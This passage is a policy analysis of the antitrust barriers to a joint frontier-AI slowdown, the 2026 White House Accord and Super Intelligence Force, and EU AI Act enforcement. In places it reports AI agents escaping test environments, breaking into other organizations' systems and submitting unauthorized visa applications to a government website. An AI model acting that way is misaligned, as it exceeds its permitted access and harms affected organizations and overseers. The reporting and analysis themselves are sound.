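David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, had replied the day before. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their companies were the frontier. But he added, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026)). He did not announce a policy of refusing waivers, but the companies had little reason to expect him to support one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when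 companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". He stressed that this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set the policy.

Sacks was right that nothing in antitrust law stops a company from delaying its own model. Anthropic has since done so. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Companies can evidently make short delays on their own, even soon after listing on the stock market.

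Longer delays are the harder problem, and Sacks's advice on them was legally careless. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If Amodei and Altman did so, antitrust law might forbid their agreement, and a social media post from a presidential adviser would not protect them in court.

### Why a pact to slow down is risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A company convicted of a criminal violation can be fined up to $100 million, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and some are already seeking to do so in the September lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down.

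Courts have long read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade. They condemn some agreements automatically, including price fixing and bare limits on output, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

If five developers agreed not to release a more capable model before July, a court could easily see the agreement as a limit on output. Customers would wait longer for a better product, and each company could keep charging for its current model without fear that a rival would release a better one. Holland & Knight think the deal's form would matter a great deal. An agreement to slow down together looks much worse than a joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own schedule.

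The developers would argue that they slowed down to protect the public. The Supreme Court considered a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to cut corners, leading to unsafe buildings and bridges.

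The Court held, without asking whether this was true, that the rule of reason leaves no room for a defense based on the assumption "that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so an industry that wanted an exception had to ask Congress for one. The Court added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", because so many products can hurt people if badly made.

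If AI developers defended a pact by saying that racing makes their models dangerous, their argument would be close to the engineers'. The Court also considered harm to the public, and gave aircraft parts as one of its examples, so it would not help the developers much to point out that an escaped model might harm millions of people who never bought anything from them. The scale of the possible harm is a better distinction. A judge might be reluctant to order companies back into a race that their own experts called catastrophic, but it would be unwise for the companies to rely on that when making a pact.

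Some joint safety rules could survive an antitrust challenge, since the Court accepted in the same case that professional rules can sometimes promote competition. If several developers built a test for dangerous cyber capabilities and agreed to run it before each release, their agreement would have a fair chance under the rule of reason, because the delay would be a side effect of a real collaboration and customers would get a more trustworthy product. A shared ceiling on computing power with no joint work behind it would be much less likely to survive.

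### Government orders and shared safety information

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. If Congress capped every developer's training runs, the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves. The same is true of separate orders to each developer under the Defense Production Act, whatever other legal problems those orders have. Rivals may also lobby together for a cap, because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects joint petitions to the government.

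A developer may also see a rival slow down and decide to do the same. But plaintiffs can use public statements as evidence of a secret understanding. If one chief executive announced a delay on condition that others match it, and the others accepted within hours, a court might find an agreement even though nobody had signed anything.

Sharing technical safety information is much less risky. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output or strategic plans. OpenAI could probably tell Anthropic how its agents had escaped from a test environment, but it should not say when it plans to release its next model.

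Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".

Companies have had little written guidance, however. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They took comments on a replacement from February to May 2026 but had published nothing when aicentral wrote *The "Safety" Cartel*. That commentary cites an argument in ProMarket that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity program, might violate section 1. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department has been considering updated guidance, but a clearer rule on sharing information about threats would not settle whether rivals may agree on the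 pace of development.

### The lawful routes to a joint slowdown

| Route | Who must act | Could it cover a joint slowdown? | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New exemption | Congress | Yes, if the text does | As much as Congress grants |
| DPA section 708 agreement | President or a delegate, with the attorney general | Possibly | A legal defense for those who follow the terms |
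| Business review letter | Justice Department | Unlikely | None |
| Research statute | Companies notify the agencies | No | Single damages for covered research |
| Standards statute | A standards body notifies the agencies | No | Single damages for the body itself |

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported, according to Asianet Newsable, that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defense bill. In Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) is more cautious about whether they succeeded.

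The proposal would help companies with joint conduct such as pooling incident records. It would not clearly let them agree to stop training, because a company that warns a rival about a danger is not promising to limit its own work. A slowdown would need a broader exemption, which would be harder to pass.

**A voluntary agreement under section 708** is the closest option in existing law to what Amodei wants. Only the president, or a Senate-confirmed official to whom he delegates the power, can start the process, by finding conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. The official must consult the attorney general and the FTC's chairman, and needs the attorney general's approval before beginning talks with industry.

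The official or a deputy then chairs the meetings at which companies draft the agreement. The attorney general and the FTC's chairman must attend or send a representative. The government has to announce each meeting at least seven days ahead and keep a full transcript. Outsiders may normally attend, though officials can close a meeting to protect secrets.

Once the agreement is drafted, the sponsoring official must certify that it is necessary. The attorney general must also find that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. The agreement can then run for up to five years. Companies that follow it can use it as a defense in antitrust cases, including criminal ones, unless they acted in order to break antitrust law.

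The government used this process during the pandemic. In March 2020 Trump delegated the power to his health and homeland security secretaries, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored an agreement. FEMA held a public meeting online in May, and the attorney general then made his finding. The agreement took effect on 17 August, less than five months after the delegation. It let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate under FEMA's supervision, with separate plans for particular products. The first plan covered protective equipment such as masks and gowns.

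Section 708 permits competitors to cooperate, but it gives the government no power to make them attend meetings, sign an agreement or stay in one. If Anthropic and OpenAI signed an agreement to slow AI training and Meta refused, Meta could keep training at full speed.

An AI agreement, like a DPA order to pause training, would also be harder to justify than the pandemic agreement because it would hold production back. The attorney general would have to explain why separate limits on each company would not work as well as an agreement. A president who calls the danger a hoax is also unlikely to make the first finding.

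Section 708 is still the best existing route for a willing administration. The companies could agree on limits and on how outsiders would check them, while antitrust enforcers attend the talks to keep the companies from discussing prices.

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The procedure covers only future conduct, so companies must ask before they act. A favorable letter reflects only the department's present intentions, and the department can still sue later. The letter does not bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs.

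The department can act quickly. In April 2020 it cleared five medical distributors to work with the government on protective equipment, under a temporary procedure in which it promised answers within seven days. The distributors had said they would not use the arrangement to raise prices or reduce output. AI developers seeking a joint slowdown could not give the same assurance about output, so a letter from the department is far better suited to an incident database or a common test.

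A 1984 law, which Congress later extended to joint production, requires courts to judge covered research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing can limit private plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple damages. Five developers could use this law to study together how to detect a model that is deceiving its testers.

Developers could not use the law to restrain their own separate research. It excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research and development, except where this is reasonably needed to protect confidential information. It would almost certainly not cover a limit on each developer's training runs.

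A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organizations that write technical standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies that take part. A standards body could safely publish a test for dangerous capabilities, but its members would run a much greater risk if they agreed among themselves to keep models that failed it off the market.

### Whether an exemption would protect the incumbents

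In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse". Other critics also think an exemption would serve incumbents. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. Ferguson warned of "barriers to entry" that would protect incumbents.

The objection is serious. Leading developers that slowed down together could save on their next training runs and keep selling their current models without worrying that the others would pull ahead. If the same companies also advised on the safety rules, they could write requirements that only they could afford to meet.

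Amodei answered a similar charge in August, before he asked for a waiver. He said Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", Fortune (2026) reports. This is the best reply if the limits apply only to the leading companies. Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). If Anthropic and OpenAI made no progress for six months while Meta continued at its present pace, Meta would overtake them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a cartel meant to protect its members.

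The reply fails if the limits also bind the companies that are catching up. Yet safety may require binding those companies once they reach the same level of capability. A good exemption would therefore expire and would apply only above a high, public threshold. It should also give the companies no say over prices, customers or who may enter the market. Congress could borrow from Section 708, which already requires government supervision and an end date.

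### Legislation after the midterm elections

Congress could avoid much of this argument by regulating each developer directly. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing imposing a duty of care on AI developers, having government auditors test their products, and possibly letting courts block unsafe releases. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might be ready for a floor vote in December.

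Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by 30 November. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and will take control in January.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published that day, proposed five principles for a federal law, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and regulators could extend the wait. In September, Amodei had described his second step as coordination among companies, but he now describes it as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI.

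A waiting period set by law would impose the same duty on each company, so the companies would need no antitrust exemption to obey it. But Trump could veto the bill creating it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

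## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Because President Trump could veto any law that binds frontier developers, the main federal arrangement covering several of them is still voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Nvidia is mainly a chip designer, so the Accord covers five of the leading American developers. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers many AI companies rely on, did not sign.

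### What the six companies promised

The Accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, in which each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls must also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
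- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that any problems get fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The companies left themselves a lot of discretion over audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. Each can choose and pay its own auditor, and two auditors might examine different things. The promise about hacking is much stricter, but probably no company can keep it yet. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems that summer.

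The four layers are parallel duties that each company can carry out alone. The signatories also agreed to act jointly by meeting regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. None of the commitments limits how fast a company develops AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignores it faces no penalty under its terms.

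Older law might supply one. The FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could bring a similar case. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. That would be much harder to show for a vague claim, such as having "robust" controls.

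The government needed little pressure to get these signatures. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, which is more than the Accord requires. Amodei had also asked for limits on the rate of progress, which the Accord does not include. The Accord mainly brought in companies that had promised less.

### The testing order of June 2026

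Trump had already taken a voluntary approach to testing on 2 June, when he ordered the government to set up a system for examining frontier models before their public release. Crowell & Moring think he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. Some lawyers had doubted that the administration could legally require such a review, and a voluntary system avoided the question.

Voluntary testing leaves open what happens if officials think a model is too dangerous to release. Ten days after the order, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline, which showed that the government had another option. Developers deciding whether to cooperate with testing then also had to consider the risk of a compulsory order later. OpenAI may have had that risk in mind when it limited the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter.

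### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, and he has cited risk management there and at the Federal Reserve as a model for AI.

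Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs of the Force: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case for excluding Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

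The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period runs from his announcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the first official meeting on 15 October, which would move the deadline to 12 February. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, the risks of AI and the possible harm from too much regulation.

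At that first meeting the Force adopted its charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. Its leaders also divided up the work:

- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the Accord.
- Michael will build a system through which AI companies can warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- The president's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".
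- A committee that includes the Justice Department and the FTC will coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection.

Sacks, who has accused the companies of wanting a cartel, is one of two co-chairs of the council of science advisers, which will analyze whether the companies can control their models. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

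The Force has no known power to fine a company, inspect a data center or stop a training run. A president can set up a group to advise him and coordinate agencies, but officials need a statute to give them authority over private companies. The Force's influence comes from its members' other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate and sue, and Hegseth can exclude a supplier from military contracts. A developer that receives a request from the Force must assume its members could also act through their own agencies.

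### Clayton and incident reporting

The Force's first case involved Anthropic, whose agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. The New York Times reported this in October, and the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

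In a television interview on 17 October, Clayton used the incident to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. He said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". He also said a company was still to blame when its AI acted autonomously: "If your product does that, you are responsible" (quoted by MeriTalk, 2026).

Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He did not name any law that required Anthropic to comply. The company had good reasons to help anyway, since its agents had interfered with a government website and it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. This is Clayton's own account, and it does not establish how much Anthropic did because the government told it to.

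His instruction still suggests how the Force might work. Officials can call a company after an incident, tell it what they expect and rely on it not to ask what legal authority they have. This is fast, and it may be enough when the company already wants to fix the problem. It would be a poor way to make a company delay a valuable model, because the company would then have a strong reason to question that authority.

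A general duty to report incidents needs a firmer basis. Congress could impose the duty by law. The administration could also try using the information-gathering powers in the Defense Production Act, as President Biden did for his 2023 reporting duty, but those powers are due to expire on 11 December. Under its reported charter, the Force is to examine whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government. Officials would still have to define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it. A company might not think a failed attempt by a model to leave a test environment is worth reporting, although a series of such attempts could be an important warning.

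Reports to the government would not by themselves make rivals work together. Suppose one developer found that its agents could escape through a flaw in widely used software. The other developers would benefit only if officials passed the warning on, but companies might report less if they expected competitors to read the details.

### The pressure behind the voluntary terms

On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks, so the companies may have known about it when they signed, but nobody has shown that officials offered signatories leniency.

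The FTC inquiry is important because it covers several rivals at once, so the agency can demand documents from all of them and compare their safety practices. It could seek similar orders carrying civil penalties against each company, but only with evidence that the company had broken the law. Ferguson leads the FTC and is one of the Force's vice chairs, so a company discussing its safety practices with the Force may be talking to the head of the agency investigating it. That could make companies more cooperative, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to limit what the companies tell the Force.

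The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases, recommend enforcement priorities and deal with the Super Intelligence Force. The memo names foreign states, criminal organizations, and people and companies that commit fraud or other unlawful acts. A frontier developer could fall into the last group, but the task force is a weaker threat to developers than its name suggests. The memo's main concern seems to be protecting American AI from theft and misuse, and the National Law Review (2026) reports that department lawyers may have to notify the task force before they open an investigation or bring charges, which could slow cases down.

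Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, made the most direct threat. In an October interview, he vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael cannot issue an export order himself, because that power belongs to the Commerce Department. But Commerce had used it in June, so companies had reason to take him seriously.

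"Cooperate" is a vague demand. In 2008 the Treasury told each bank exactly how much capital to take and on what terms. A developer that wants to satisfy Michael, by contrast, can't be sure whether he expects incident reports, early access to models, an auditor or different contract terms. Vagueness may make companies more cautious in general, but it is a poor way to get five of them to do the same thing.

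### How *NRA v. Vullo* limits informal threats

The main constitutional limit on threats like these comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a unanimous Supreme Court decision from May 2024. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to consider the risks of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA).

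The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials can criticize a group, try to persuade companies to drop it, and punish real violations of the law. But they cannot use the threat of punishment to suppress speech they dislike, either directly or by pressing a third party. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the official mentioned bad consequences, and whether the company took the words as a threat.

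Michael's statement looks like a threat by most of these tests. But *Vullo* protects speech and does not stop officials from pressing a company to change its conduct. A developer that hid a break-in could hardly argue that the government was punishing its opinions. It would have a much better case if officials threatened export controls because they disliked its chief executive's criticism of them or the political views in its model's answers. Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon rested partly on a closely related rule against retaliation for speech.

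Suing over a threat is also unattractive. After the Supreme Court's decision, an appeals court held in July 2025 that the NRA could not recover damages from Vullo because the law was not clear enough in 2018. Developers could seek an injunction instead, but they would first need to show a real threat to their speech. They would also be suing officials whose licenses and contracts they want. *Vullo* therefore protects a company that refuses to be silenced, but officials can still readily extract safety promises.

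### How companies kept their promises of 2023

Biden obtained similar promises. Seven companies signed them in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. Their eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, and publicly reporting what their models could and couldn't do. Of the six companies that signed the Accord, all but xAI had made the earlier promises.

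*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies. The researchers broke the commitments into specific criteria and gave a company credit only for actions it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

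These scores measure disclosure more than behavior. A company might protect its weights well but say little about it, because describing its defenses could help thieves. The low security scores are therefore weak evidence that the companies were careless, but good evidence that the public could not tell whether they had kept an important promise. The range of scores also shows that companies behaved differently even after signing the same document.

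The Accord could do better if its outside auditors check things that companies won't describe publicly. But its signatories did not promise to publish the auditors' findings, and if those stay private, a future study would have the same problem.

### What the signatories had done by December

On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of all six companies and set dates for some of the commitments. The dates come from a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

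| Commitment | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee | 31 January 2027, as an aim |

The companies jointly accepted dates, which the Accord had lacked, so none had to worry that its rivals would start much later. The dates also fall just before the Force's report is due, which gives the companies some reason to meet them. Anyone arguing that voluntary promises had failed could cite a company that had hired no auditor by February.

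But most of these steps are easy. Crowell & Moring notes that many developers already had internal safety teams. A company can hire an auditor without letting it see unreleased models, and a committee can meet once without changing anything. The companies only "aim" to hold that meeting by the end of January.

The White House described the six companies' progress collectively, and no signatory appears to have published its own record of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic took the most relevant steps, but these did not come from the Accord. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two states, its nonprofit already had a safety committee that could halt a release. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators before the signing, and its later decision to delay pretraining by six weeks went beyond the Accord's text. There is no public evidence that Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI made any specific change because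 of the Accord.

It is too early to call this a failure, since none of the dates has passed. In January, outsiders could learn a lot from whether each company names its auditor and says what the auditor may examine. An auditor with access to training runs and internal uses of AI could have caught some of the problems behind last summer's incidents, but a review of written policies alone probably could not have.

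### Self-regulation or a first step

Trump described the Accord as companies policing themselves, and many critics agree. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or be a public relations exercise. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence in the technology.

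Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, takes a middle position. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he argues that self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust also require companies to work with the government and others. That is plausible for safety work companies already want to do, but less so for a long delay, which each company would want its rivals to begin first.

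The text gives some support to the view that the Accord is a first step. The signatories accepted that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous AI development, already shares several of the Accord's ideas, including outside evaluation and stronger internal risk management. A company that has publicly called audits critical to a safe future will find it awkward to lobby against a law that requires them.

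Voluntary commitments have also preceded binding rules before. Biden announced the first voluntary commitments in July 2023, and three months later he ordered developers to report on their most powerful models. Trump, however, has repeatedly rejected new regulation. The Accord could delay legislation if companies persuade Congress that they are already handling the problem. Under Trump, it is more likely to provide wording for a future law than to lead to one.

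### What the election changed

The midterm elections of November 2026 made such a law more likely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. He supports stricter rules for AI but expects a strong standalone bill to be hard to pass.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need only four Republican votes, and several Republican senators already favor action. Overriding a veto would require 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House, along with every Democrat. Wiblin thinks Congress would struggle to reach those numbers without weakening the bill.

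Narrower measures have a better chance. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies could win support from two-thirds of each chamber. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill the government needs in order to keep operating, which a president would find hard to veto. Incident reporting looks especially promising because Clayton has said the administration is also considering it.

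From January, the new Democratic majority's committee chairs can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature, subject to each committee's rules. They could ask all six signatories for their auditors' reports and question executives under oath about which parts of the Accord their companies have carried out. A hearing cannot force a company to hire a better auditor, but lying to Congress is a crime, so the companies would have to be much more careful about what they claimed to have done.

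## Statutes that bind every large developer: the EU, China and US states

The Accord is voluntary, but the EU, China and several American states already have laws that apply to every large developer in their markets. A law that makes every developer spend a month testing each new model before release delays them all equally, whereas the June order against Anthropic left customers free to switch to OpenAI.

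The same duty can burden some developers more than others. A month of testing is harder on a company that releases a model every eight weeks than on one that releases a model every year. Developers below a law's threshold or outside its territory avoid the burden entirely.

### The EU's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for AI models on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group, a threshold ten times lower than the one in Biden's 2023 order. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these providers must:

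- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Commission has said the risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.

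The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. Article 101 of the EU AI Act gives the provider the right to see the preliminary findings and respond before the Commission decides. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

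The act reserves its highest fines for banned uses of AI. Since 2 December 2026, a company that offers a system for making sexual images of people without their consent has faced fines of up to 7% of its turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A developer that neglects the risk of losing control of its model faces a maximum of less than half that percentage.

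The law is also weaker before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Providers must still notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials can start asking questions early. But the Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern its availability to customers. The Commission could use them to keep a model out of Europe, but it would have great difficulty using them to stop a training run in Texas.

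### The code of practice and Meta's refusal

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, so a group of 13 independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese company was on the list when TechInformed described it.

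Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). Meta still has to obey the act itself (Euronews, 2025).

A company that refuses to sign the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and it loses the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which could help a signatory. Commission guidelines warn that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information, because officials will know less about how they work. There is no public sign that Meta has been penalized so far. For a company with a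 large legal department, refusal has probably meant more paperwork and less predictable treatment.

The code has also led to some joint action. Its signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently, according to a copy of the Commission's page kept by AI for Less Suffering. Rival developers can use it to discuss what an adequate risk assessment looks like, with a regulator present. It is not a forum for agreeing to delay models, and the act gives companies that try to do so no protection from competition law.

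### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty others received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). She later confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa's *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

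The requests were almost certainly binding, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about some other AI products, but for general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 91* says that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine a provider that does not.

The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluators should test their models. Biden's reporting duty set no common testing method. If the ten companies follow the same guidance, the Commission can see which has the weakest safeguards.

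On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer or restricted any model under these powers.

This restraint is partly deliberate. In the European Commission's official explanation, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and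 recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how long a fine might take. The Commission began supervising the largest platforms under that law in April 2023 and imposed its first fine, on X, in December 2025. It has since fined Temu and AliExpress, so three companies have paid penalties after more than a dozen proceedings, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. Other companies changed their behavior without a fine. The Commission recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram because Meta promised to make illegal content easier to report.

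Draft rules from October 2026 would restart the five-year time limit for fines whenever the Commission took one of six investigative steps, up to a total of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). AI developers therefore could not avoid a fine simply by waiting out a slow investigation, but by the time the fine arrived, they would probably have replaced the model several times.

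The AI Act therefore mainly imposes parallel duties on the companies, with some joint work through the taskforce. It could come closer to mutual restraint if the Commission required the same safety measure from all ten companies before any of them released a more capable model in Europe. The Commission would still have to justify the measure for each provider, because the act has no procedure for suspending a whole class of models at once.

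### China's registration system

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice this covers almost every general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

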